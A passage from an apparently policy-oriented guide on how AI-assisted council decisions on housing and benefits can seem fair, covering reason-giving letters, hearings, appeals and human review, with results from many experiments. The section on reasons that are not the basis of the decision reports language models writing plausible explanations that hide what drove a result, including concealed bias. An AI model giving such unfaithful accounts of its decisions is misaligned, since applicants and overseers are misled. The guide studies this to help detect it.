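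The gap also closed more in some cases than in others. For daycare places, it fell from 0.63 to 0.26 with causal reasons and 0.36 with counterfactual ones, and both gaps were still statistically significant. For the master's programme, it almost disappeared, at 0.06 and 0.08. For the asylum seeker, it was 0.18 and 0.22. Henning and Langenbach count this as effectively closed because neither figure differs significantly from zero. But each comparison involved only about 850 people, so the true gap could still be around 0.4.

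A council shouldn't expect the same gains in every service. In Esch's experiment, the level of explanation made no difference. Henning and Langenbach used cases with clear rules and simple facts, and they point out that nobody knows how well such reasons work when a decision involves discretion or people dispute the criteria.

### Cause or counterfactual

On average, participants rated causal and counterfactual reasons about equally. The daycare case was the exception, possibly because of the wording. The causal letter cited a lack of places, while the counterfactual letter said the mother could have considered centres further from home, which may have sounded like blaming her.

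A counterfactual reason can get a high fairness rating without being useful. One version of the asylum seeker's letter said the authority would have approved his transfer if his wife or minor child, rather than his sister, lived in Hamburg. He can't act on this, yet that version had the highest average rating of the five in his case. So a council can't tell from fairness ratings whether its reasons help people.

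Experiments on trust support the general value of explanations. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested the effects of accessibility (whether outsiders can examine the algorithm) and explainability (whether people get an explanation of its result). It used two cases, a denied visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explainability did more for trust, and some of the benefit extended to the human decision-maker. But the effects differed between the two cases, so they may depend on the kind of decision.

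Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025. FORRT, an open-science organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Explainability again increased trust, but this time accessibility mattered too. Publishing the algorithm may therefore be worthwhile, but it can't replace an explanation in the letter.

Grimmelikhuijsen also worked on *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, which used a mock version of a Dutch police system that gives people recommendations. In the first experiment, with 717 people, any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. It didn't matter much whether it covered the procedure, the rationale or both. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added specific instructions on how people could get the result they wanted. According to *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*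 (2021), an earlier abstract of the same work, these instructions had a "limited but real effect on trust".

This suggests that a council can choose between a causal and a counterfactual reason based on which one the applicant needs, since both will usually have a similar effect on perceived fairness.

### One housing refusal in five versions

Suppose Mr Hale applies to join a council's housing register on 1 October 2026. Applicants must have lived in the borough for the last three years and owe less than £500 in rent. The council refuses him because his tenancy began on 1 June 2024. But he had lived in the borough since July 2023, staying at first with his sister.

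| Version | What the letter adds | What Mr Hale learns | What he can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | "We cannot add you to the housing register." | The result | The result, but he has to guess why |
| Empty reason | "We made this decision under our current allocation rules." | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Abstract rule | "You must have lived in the borough for the last three years and owe less than £500 in rent." | Both conditions, but not which one he failed | The rule itself; he can also send evidence on both conditions and hope that it helps |
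| Causal (after the rule) | "You do not meet the residence condition because your tenancy at 14 Mill Lane began on 1 June 2024." | Which condition he failed and which fact the council used | The date, and the assumption that he moved to the borough when his tenancy began |
| Counterfactual (after the rule) | "If you had lived in the borough since 1 October 2023, we would have added you to the register." | Which condition he failed and which date he had to meet | The finding that he arrived too late, but he can't see what it rests on |

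Mr Hale can see the council's mistake from the causal letter and what he needs to prove from the counterfactual letter. The council could give both explanations in one letter: "We counted your residence from 1 June 2024, when your tenancy at 14 Mill Lane began. To qualify, you need to have lived in the borough since 1 October 2023." Henning and Langenbach didn't test this combination, but it adds little length and gives him what he needs to reply.

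The empty reason gives him no useful information, yet it raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points in the experiment. In the signed letters it did about as well as the abstract rule, and in the signed university letters it did better than the rule and about as well as the individualised reasons, perhaps because the admission rule was long and complicated.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) traces this effect to research by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people notice when an explanation is missing but may accept an empty one, especially when the inconvenience is small. The researchers suggested that people examine an explanation's content only when something prompts them to. Losing a chance of a home is a strong prompt, so Mr Hale would probably be harder to satisfy than people reading about a stranger. An empty reason would also fail to meet any legal duty to give reasons.

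### When the reasons are not the basis of the decision

The greatest danger with AI-written reasons is that a language model can produce a fluent, specific explanation that had nothing to do with the decision. Suppose Mr Hale also owes £900 in rent, and the officer refused him only for that reason, without looking at how long he had lived in the borough. The council then gives a language model his whole file and asks for a refusal letter. The model finds the residence rule and the tenancy date, and writes the causal sentence shown in the table.

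That sentence looks like a good reason. Mr Hale spends two weeks collecting letters from his doctor and his sister to prove that he arrived in 2023. The council accepts his evidence but refuses him again because he owes rent, a debt he could have spent those two weeks arranging to pay off.

His first letter might well have scored as highly as an honest one. Henning and Langenbach's participants saw only a short description of the case and the letter, so they couldn't check whether the stated reason was the real one. The gain of 1.22 points measures how people react to a plausible, specific reason. A council could therefore raise its fairness ratings with invented reasons while making it harder for people to challenge its decisions.

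The cause of a mismatch between the stated and real reasons depends on who or what made the decision. If an officer decided, a language model can give her real reasons only if she recorded them. If a program applied fixed rules, the real reasons are the rules that led to the refusal, and the program can list them. If a language model decided, the explanation it generates when asked may not describe what determined the result.

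*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this. The researchers changed details in a question, such as facts about a person, to see which ones affected a model's answer, then compared these with the details that the model's explanation implied were important. In a test of social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias, and in medical questions, some misrepresented which evidence had affected the answers. A housing model could likewise refuse people partly because of their nationality but cite only their tenancy dates in every explanation.

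Models also give reasons that the file contradicts. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, and to explain what was missing from one they had rejected. In a pilot with three models, about 32% of the specific complaints were about facts that the profile did contain. The equivalent in a benefits office would be refusing a claim because the applicant didn't send a bank statement, when the statement is on page four of the file. These models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and the questions weren't about public services, so the rate may be very different in practice.

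Rastogi then tested whether the stated reasons influenced the model's choice by adding the missing fact to the profile and asking again. In one of three sets of tests, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. But the result didn't hold in the other two sets when Rastogi added the fact to the rejected profile, and the sentence's position also affected the choice. The stated reasons may have had some influence, but a council can't assume that they did.

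### Reasons that are true but incomplete

Even the real reason can mislead someone if it isn't the only one. Arunkumar (2026) tested this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* with 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including those for US public housing, food assistance and student aid. In one example, a family had too much money to qualify for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. A model mentioned only the money, so if the family reduced its savings and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

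Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it mentions could reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. When a refusal has several grounds, each sufficient for refusal, the explanation is recourse-valid only if it mentions at least one changeable fact from every ground. Mr Hale was refused on two grounds, his length of residence and his rent debt. A letter that mentions only his residence is not recourse-valid, because the debt would still keep him off the register.

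In six of the seven sets of rules, people who were refused on several grounds but told only one would still be refused at least 96% of the time after fixing that one. This figure comes from made-up cases that covered every combination of facts equally, so it doesn't measure how often real applicants have several grounds against them.

The five leading models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of the refusals in the multi-reason test, but averaged only 84% when there were four or more grounds for refusal. The 11 smallest models gave valid explanations for only 23% to 70% of the refusals in the test, which matters to a council that runs a small model on its own computers to keep files private.

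These figures are also generous, because an explanation counts as valid if at least one change to the facts it mentions would work, even one it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar asked 13 of the models, mostly small ones, to explain the refusal to the applicant and then applied the exact changes they proposed. The advice worked in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for each of the 14 open models that had started below 90%. The explanations also became longer, and most of the small models mentioned more irrelevant facts. Asking three small models to state exactly what the person should change didn't help.

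Arunkumar's test had no human readers, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had people rate the fairness of an official refusal whose reasons were written by a language model. Henning and Langenbach's results show what accurate, well-written reasons can achieve, but Arunkumar's show that models don't reliably write useful ones on their own.

### Building the letter from the decision record

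The safest approach is for the officer to record her findings before the model writes anything. For Mr Hale, the record needs only two lines:

| Rule | Fact | Evidence on file | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived in the borough for the last three years | Tenancy began on 1 June 2024 | Tenancy agreement | Not met |
| Owes less than £500 in rent | Owes £900 | Rent account, 28 September 2026 | Not met |

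The model should then write the letter from this record and the text of the rules, not from the whole file. If a program made the decision, it should produce the same kind of record. Arunkumar's results support this approach. When three small models received every ground for the refusal, 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid. When a stronger model didn't receive the rules, its share of recourse-valid explanations fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% for public housing.

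The officer also has to address both conditions to complete the record. If she had left the residence line blank because she hadn't checked it, the letter should not give residence as a reason. It could still tell Mr Hale that the council hasn't assessed that condition, so that he doesn't assume the rent is his only problem.

Next, someone should check that every reason in the draft matches a line in the record, and that the line matches the evidence. Ordinary software can compare dates and amounts, but a person has to judge whether a tenancy agreement proves when someone moved to the borough.

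A second language model can help check an explanation if the council asks it whether acting on the explanation would change the decision. Arunkumar asked three models to rate explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations, and the best model could tell recourse-valid explanations from the others only slightly better than chance. When asked whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved, that model ranked a recourse-valid explanation above an invalid one 97% of the time. A council should therefore ask, "If Mr Hale fixed everything in this letter, would we accept him?"

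Finally, the decision-maker should confirm that the letter gives all her actual reasons and no others. She should compare it with what she recorded at the time, because her memory is not a reliable check. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made, after researchers secretly switched the outcomes. An officer who reads a persuasive draft a week later could sincerely believe that it describes her thinking at the time.

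A good explanation can also make a wrong decision harder to spot. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an explanation were more likely to adopt a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, found that Dutch police officers followed AI recommendations that matched their own intuition, and that explanations had no effect on their trust. An officer who already believes that Mr Hale should be refused may therefore approve any plausible reason for refusing him.

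The council can reduce this risk by showing the officer the evidence on both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a user study in which explanations that covered both the strengths and the weaknesses of an AI's answer led to the least misplaced trust. In Mr Hale's case, the officer would see the tenancy agreement next to the line on his form where he gave his sister's address. That could prompt her to ask when he moved in.

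If a draft letter contains a reason that the decision-maker didn't rely on, she should delete it, even if it is a good one. If she thinks it should count against the recipient, she needs to reopen the decision, look at the evidence and record a new finding before the letter goes out. Adding the reason to the record afterwards to match the letter would hide the fact that nobody had considered it.

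## Giving people a hearing and a way to appeal

Even if the council accurately explains in its letter why it refused her claim, the woman in the rent case receives the letter too late to influence the first decision. The council can give her a say before it decides, by asking her whose money is in the account, and afterwards, by letting her challenge the refusal.

If the council asks people for their side before refusing them, they all get a say, including those who would never appeal because they are ill or assume the council must be right. Relying on appeals costs the council less because only some people appeal. But the claimant may go weeks without help with her rent, and she has to persuade an organisation that has already committed itself to an answer.

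A chance to comment may matter even to people who don't take it up. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 students, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair the students thought the process was, but actually speaking did not. A council shouldn't judge an invitation to comment only by the number of replies.

### A hearing in front of a machine

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether a hearing still matters when a machine conducts it. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read about John, who wanted either a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail while awaiting trial for a drugs offence, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

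When the algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. The reasoning was either understandable, with a flowchart showing how much each factor mattered, or too complex to describe in simple terms.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, ratings were 0.47 points lower when an algorithm made the decision, while a hearing and understandable reasoning each raised them by about 0.3. The drop for algorithms did not clearly differ between the three cases. This is surprising, because other studies found that people mind algorithms less for mechanical tasks, and checking a camera lens for a smudge seems more mechanical than sentencing someone. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

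In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail case with 5,086 people, mainly to find out whether a hearing helps a machine as much as it helps a human. These are the average ratings:

| Who decided | No hearing | Hearing | Gain from the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 0.36 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 0.23 |
| Gap | 0.52 | 0.65 | – |

Participants clearly saw some value in a hearing before a machine, but it closed less than half of the gap in scores between the algorithm and a human. The algorithm with a hearing still scored 0.29 points below a human who decided without one.

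The algorithm matched the human's fairness score only when it offered both a hearing and understandable reasoning and the human offered neither. If the two effects add up, both score about 4.4 in that case, while a human who offers both scores about 5.1. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", meaning that a machine can make up for its disadvantage by offering more than the human does. People still see the human as fairer when both offer the same.

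When both offer a hearing, the gap is 0.65 points, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. That is close to the gap in the police chat experiment and the one Henning and Langenbach found for letters without reasons.

In both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a hearing raised the human judge's ratings more than the AI judge's, although neither difference was statistically significant. Combining the experiments, with more weight on the larger one, gives a difference of about 0.17 points, right at the edge of significance. Their conclusion that a hearing helps both kinds of judge about equally is therefore less certain than they suggest.

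The value of adding hearings to offset the perceived unfairness of AI decisions depends on what a public body does now. Many benefits officers decide from the file and never speak to the claimant. If using AI saved enough money to give every claimant a proper hearing, the new process could seem about as fair as the old one. An appeals office that already holds hearings, like Nevada's, has much less to add. If it replaced its referees with an AI system, perceived fairness would probably fall even if it kept the hearings.

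The experiment may understate the benefit of a hearing, because about a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had one, whereas someone who had explained her own savings at a hearing would remember it.

Chen and colleagues also looked at why people rated the algorithm lower than the human. Participants had read that both were highly accurate, but doubts about the algorithm's accuracy still accounted for 29% of the gap. Doubts about whether it had considered all the facts accounted for 27%. Only 12% came from doubts about whether it understood John's perspective, and 2% from doubts about whether John felt he had a chance to speak.

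This favours the instrumental account over the relational one. However, the calculation is valid only if nothing shaped both these beliefs and the fairness ratings except factors the researchers adjusted for, such as trust in legal authorities. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it poorly on every question, as may have happened in the police chat experiment.

### Being able to contest a refusal

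Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied what people can do after a decision. They had 267 people read about Kim, who applied for a bank loan to buy a house or go on holiday. The bank's algorithm refused the application. Some participants also read an explanation of how the algorithm had weighed Kim's details and what would have changed the result. Some read that a bank employee checked any case in which the algorithm was unsure.

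The researchers also varied Kim's options for contesting the refusal. One group read that Kim had none because of time constraints. Another read that Kim could object and send new information to the same system. A third read that Kim could ask a human who hadn't been involved to make a completely new decision from the same information.

Participants rated informational fairness (how well the bank explained the decision) separately from procedural fairness. Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and being able to contest the decision raised ratings of procedural fairness. Being able to contest helped about as much whether or not participants got an explanation. Overall fairness ratings were more strongly linked to procedural than to informational fairness, so a council shouldn't expect a well-written refusal to make up for a poor appeal process.

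Having an employee check uncertain cases had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. But this is a weak form of human involvement. An official with final authority over every case may do more, as Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*.

The result for contesting comes partly from how the questionnaire measured procedural fairness. The score was the average of seven answers, including one on whether Kim could get the decision corrected. That answer changed by far the most, which mainly shows that participants had noticed the appeal they'd just read about.

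On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for whether Kim had a say rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 when Kim could object and −0.65 when a new person would decide. The rating for Kim's influence over the outcome rose from −1.69 to −1.21 and −1.30 in the same two cases. Even with an appeal, participants on average still disagreed that Kim had a say or any influence.

The two kinds of appeal scored about the same on overall procedural fairness, but participants found the one with a human reviewer more ethical. In the written answers, 47 of the 267 participants wanted people in Kim's position to be able to discuss the decision with a human.

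A public body will probably gain less than this from offering an appeal, because the law often already requires one. The group without an appeal also read a rather poor excuse for not having one. In Dong's welfare study, the chance of redress made no significant difference to people's preferences. People may see a machine's decision as fairer when they can appeal it, but still prefer an official to make it.

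### Whether people value appeals only for correcting errors

If people value appeals only because they correct mistakes, appeals should matter less to them as the system gets more accurate. An agency with a very accurate system could then argue that it no longer needs to offer much opportunity to appeal. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the prediction that accuracy reduces the value of appeals with 1,919 American job seekers. Their experiment concerned private employers, so its results may not hold for public bodies.

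The study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the one they would rather face. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also differed in who made the decision and in whether they offered an explanation, human evaluation from the start, human review after a rejection, and an independent check for bias.

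| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Option of human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
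| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent check for bias | 6.8 |

An appeal's effect averaged about 16 points and changed by less than 3 points in either direction between error rates of 10% and 30%. If people valued an appeal only because it corrects a fixed share of wrongful rejections, its effect would have tripled, from roughly 8 points to 23.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the instrumental account. It is consistent with people valuing an appeal partly because it shows respect for them, but Wang and colleagues point out that it also fits other explanations. Applicants may doubt that an employer whose system makes many errors would run a good appeal, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Participants may also have used a simpler method than these theories suggest, counting each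 system's good features without considering how they work together.

The appeal in the experiment was also free and took no effort, whereas a real one may involve forms, delay and worry. A rejected applicant can apply to another company, but a benefits claimant has only one council, so appeals probably matter more to the claimant. The experiment can't show how much more. An agency still shouldn't assume that people will stop caring about appeals once its system becomes accurate.

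### Four ways to let a claimant respond

A benefits or housing office has several ways to give people voice, each of which can go wrong.

| Option | What it gives the person | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a draft finding, before the decision | She sees what is about to count against her and can answer it | She misses the deadline, or the officer treats the draft as settled |
| A call with an official, before or after | She can explain things the form didn't ask about, and the official can ask questions | The official can't change the result, or takes no notes for the person who can |
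| Correction of a fact, usually after | She can fix a wrong date or amount without making a legal argument | The office corrects its records but doesn't reconsider the decision |
| A full appeal, after | Someone new looks at the facts, the rule and any judgement involved, and can replace the decision | It is slow, many people never start one, and the reviewer may rely on the same faulty AI summary |

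For the rent claim, a draft finding would probably work best, because the decision depends on one fact. The council could write: "We plan to count all £17,200 as your savings. If any of it belongs to someone else, tell us by 14 May and say how you can show this." It would need to send this only to people it expects to refuse. A general invitation to "provide any further information" would be much less useful, because the claimant has already told the council about her mother and doesn't know that it matters.

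A phone call is better when the decision depends on someone's circumstances, such as whether a homeless man could safely return to his parents' home. He may not know which details matter, and an official can ask about them. But a call favours people who are confident on the phone, so he should be able to reply in writing as well.

Whichever option the council chooses, the officer should read the claimant's original comments, because an AI summary of them can leave out the £5,000 as easily as a summary of her form can.

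The notice should make clear that asking to correct a fact is different from appealing. Someone refused homelessness help normally has 21 days to ask for a statutory review, and could spend all that time waiting for a reply about a wrong date. The simplest solution is to treat any message that disputes the result as a request for a review, unless the person says otherwise.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could make appeals more accessible, but warns about errors that spread and officials who defer to AI. A tool that turns a claimant's own account into a clear appeal letter would help people who struggle with writing. The council shouldn't be the only source of such help, because its tool might steer people away from the arguments the council finds hardest to answer.

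### Asking people and then ignoring them

Asking for someone's views and then ignoring them can be worse than not asking. *The Value of Voice in an Experimental Labor Market* describes an experiment in which employers could ask workers what wage they wanted before setting their pay. Workers then chose how hard to work. When the wage was high, workers who had been asked worked harder than those who received the same wage without being asked, but when it was low, they worked less hard.

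Being asked probably raised the workers' hopes, and the low wage then suggested that their employer had ignored them. Workers who weren't asked could attribute low pay to a fixed policy. A benefits refusal is similar to the low wage, because the person has just explained why she needs the money.

A 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, cited by Wang and colleagues, seems to contradict this. People thought a process was fairer if they could speak, even when they spoke too late to change the decision. But that experiment measured fairness ratings, while the other measured effort. People may also forgive an authority more readily if it admits their views can't change the result than if it seems to have invited them for show.

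Chen and colleagues warn that an authority could have a machine hold long hearings that make no difference to the result. To avoid this, a council should ask only about things that can affect its decision. It should ask whose money is in the account, but not whether the £16,000 limit is fair, because it can't waive the limit for one person.

The decision should then explain what difference her answer made. If the council accepts it, the council could write, "You told us that £5,000 belongs to your mother, so we have not counted it." If it doesn't, it could write, "We still count the £5,000 because your statements show that you spent some of it on your own bills." The second letter may disappoint her, but it answers her point and gives her something specific to dispute.

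*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes making this a duty. Authorities would have to reconsider decisions by set deadlines, respond to substantial points, and publish a register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. A council could also include in the register the number of draft findings that changed after people commented. If it invited 2,000 comments and none of them changed anything, it would have good reason to suspect that nobody who could change a decision was reading them.

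### Access to evidence

To challenge a decision, a person must be able to show that it is wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that an explanation alone doesn't achieve this, because the person can't check whether it is true.

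Stewart describes five ways a challenge can fail. The person may not know the reason for the decision, or may know it but have no evidence to test it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it. They may find a reviewer who has no clear standards, or win and still not get the decision corrected. Better letters solve only the first problem.

To support the argument, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had finished. People who had obtained some evidence about how the system treated them succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those with none succeeded in one of 11. Among people with evidence, the quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference to their success.

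These figures greatly overstate how much evidence would help an ordinary claimant. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and claimants with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Stewart acknowledges this and doesn't claim that access caused the success. The classification also favours the argument, because in borderline cases Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that probably have better cases anyway. Stewart also classified every case alone, and the group without evidence had only 11 cases.

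The reasoning behind the proposal is stronger than the figures. Stewart wants people to be able to check the information a system used, compare their treatment with that of others, and test the system themselves. Someone who was refused could ask for access to a copy of the system, change details of her application up to 50 times and see whether the result changed. An unexplained difference would be grounds for an appeal but wouldn't automatically overturn the decision.

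Stewart applies this to *Louis v. SafeRent*, a US lawsuit over software that scores people who apply to rent a home. According to Stewart, the lawsuit showed that the software penalised past evictions without checking whether a landlord had evicted the tenant in retaliation, which disadvantaged Black applicants. But the plaintiffs' best-known complaints were that the score relied too heavily on credit history and ignored the housing vouchers that would pay much of the rent. The case settled in 2024. Stewart's version is therefore better treated as an illustration, though it is still a useful test.

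If the explanation were "eviction history", the applicant would know what had counted against her, but not that the reason for the eviction made no difference to her score. With a copy of the software, she could remove the eviction and see her score rise, then change the reason for it and see the score stay the same. She would not have to file a lawsuit to learn this before asking why a landlord's retaliation should count against her.

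The test would work only if she thought of trying it and the software had a field for the reason. Stewart proposes standard sets of tests and publicly funded help, which would partly solve this problem. But experimenting with her own application could not show that the software disadvantages Black applicants as a group, because that depends on how many of them have evictions on record. She would need other people's results, which a regulator or a tenants' organisation is better placed to collect.

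The woman in the rent case needs much less. The rule is simple arithmetic, so she would learn nothing new from a copy of the software. She needs the bank statement the council used, any AI summary the officer read, and whatever the officer wrote about the £5,000. If neither the summary nor the officer's notes mention her mother, she has strong evidence that nobody considered the money, and she can say so in her appeal. The council could send these pages with the refusal, after removing any details about other people that she isn't entitled to see.

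## Deciding how much a human must be involved

The woman in the rent case would not need to appeal if an officer noticed her mother's £5,000 before the refusal went out. Human review is meant to catch such mistakes by having an official who can change the result check a decision before the council issues it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping "a human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the US. But the phrase covers very different amounts of human work.

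| Arrangement | What the official does | In the rent case |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Nothing before the notice goes out | Software compares the balance with the limit and refuses the claim |
| Review of some cases | Checks a sample, or the cases that the software flags | An officer sees the claim only if the software flags it |
| Approval of every draft | Reads the AI's draft decision and approves or changes it | An officer reads the drafted refusal and signs it |
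| Separate analysis | Works through the evidence as well as seeing the AI's assessment | An officer reads the form and the bank statements, then compares her conclusion with the AI's |
| AI for wording only | Decides and records the reasons | An officer decides whose money it is, and the AI turns her notes into a letter |

Full automation can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

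An office can involve people more in some decisions than in others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the human role to the stakes, with a person approving decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. A benefits office could let software grant straightforward claims and send every proposed refusal to an officer. It would overpay some people by mistake, but an overpayment is usually easier to put right than an eviction that follows a wrongful refusal.

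### How fair each arrangement seems

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested four levels of human involvement in a study of 1,598 Americans. Each participant read about one level in three settings: a police officer deciding where violent crime was likely, a school board choosing which students to admit, and an immigration officer choosing where to place refugees.

At one extreme, a human analysed the case and decided. At the other, an algorithm did both and no human could override it. In the two versions in between, an official saw the algorithm's assessment and made the final decision. In one of these, the official also analysed every case separately. In the other, the official did so only sometimes and usually relied on the algorithm alone. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the result of any case.

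| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Human with algorithm, always a separate analysis | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human with algorithm, sometimes a separate analysis | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People thought it was fairer for a human and an algorithm to both analyse a case than for a human to do it alone, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Much of this difference came from a belief that the combination would be more accurate. Gaining these few tenths of a point is expensive, because the official still does all the old work and the agency also pays for the software.

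Participants expected the algorithm acting alone to be about as accurate as the human, and its disadvantage hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for these expectations. Doubts about accuracy therefore do not explain its low rating, which supports the relational account. The evidence is mixed, however, because in the robot court experiments the researchers attributed more than a quarter of the gap to such doubts. In both studies, the researchers inferred people's reasons from other answers on the same questionnaire.

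On average, an official who usually followed the algorithm scored about the same as a human who decided alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people will accept moderate delegation. But that average combines a statistically significant drop of 0.29 points in school admissions with a rise of 0.23 in policing that may be due to chance.

The human police officer started with a low rating, possibly because of public anger about police abuses such as the murder of George Floyd. A benefits claim is more like a school application than a patrol plan, because someone has to assess one person's circumstances. A benefits office whose staff usually follow the algorithm is therefore likely to seem somewhat less fair.

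### When a brief look is enough

In 2026, Chen and colleagues, now working with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, followed up their work on robot courts with two experiments involving 7,651 participants. The cases concerned sentencing, bail and arbitration. Either a human or an algorithm decided the case, or a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority. The researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief.

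People again saw the algorithm as less fair than the human. But when a human reviewed the recommendation, the gap disappeared, even if the review was minimal.

This result is more favorable to light review than the school admissions result, possibly because the reviews were light in different ways. Chen's judge looked briefly at the case, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's official often did no separate analysis. People may care much more about whether someone looks at their own case than about how long it takes. They may also trust a judge, but perhaps not a junior benefits officer, to spot a problem quickly.

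The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. An official's signature would understandably reassure people less if they distrust officials, and the result fits Miller and Keiser's finding that many Black participants preferred a camera to White police officers.

The subgroup result looks less settled than the main one. In September 2025, with about 4,800 observations, Chen and colleagues reported that the gap between robot and human courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. By March 2026, with more than 7,400 observations, they instead emphasised that Black participants rated the combined courts as less fair than White participants did. Both findings can be true, but dividing a sample in several ways also makes chance differences more likely to appear. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, Black participants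 gave higher fairness ratings overall than other participants did.

A smaller experiment supports the main result. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 264 people rate a legal decision. Participants thought it less fair when it came from an AI judge, but viewed a joint human-AI decision much like a human one. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the joint and human decisions.

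### Where human judgement helps

Horvath and colleagues studied decisions more ordinary than criminal sentencing, which few council decisions resemble. They asked 2,143 people in the UK about the use of AI to process visas and parking permits. More human involvement usually helped, but giving officials wide discretion over parking permits did not.

This is probably because a parking permit depends on simple facts, such as an address. Wide discretion adds little except the risk that one neighbour gets a permit and another doesn't. A visa officer may have to decide whether an applicant's account of her plans is believable, which seems to need a person.

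In the rent claim, a council with limited staff time should therefore have an officer look into who owns the £5,000 and let software compare the amount with the savings limit.

It also matters who the reviewer is. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 holiday rental hosts. They then ran an experiment with 223 people, using a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals, based on a system Amsterdam had proposed. Software made the decisions alone in some versions and with human involvement in others.

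Participants rated the decision-maker on ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and integrity (keeping to principles they find acceptable). Human involvement raised the ratings for ability and benevolence, and possibly for integrity. It made little difference whether the software followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities, or whether its data were public.

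Ability and integrity seemed to explain why human involvement affected perceived fairness. This is a little surprising because Tyler's work on trustworthy motives suggests that goodwill should matter too. A council that wants its reviewers to increase perceived fairness should probably choose people who know the rules well and apply them honestly before considering whether they seem kind.

The evidence for this is only moderate. The researchers did not compare competent reviewers with incompetent ones, and participants rated the human and the software together. People who agreed with the city's rental policy may have rated the decision-maker's integrity higher, so part of the apparent confidence in the reviewer could reflect approval of the policy.

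Adding a human does not always help. In an earlier experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, having an employee check only uncertain loan decisions made no detectable difference. That result fits the idea that people want someone to look at their own case. But Yurrita and colleagues also cite a study that found no benefit even when a human supervised every decision, so the idea can't be the full explanation.

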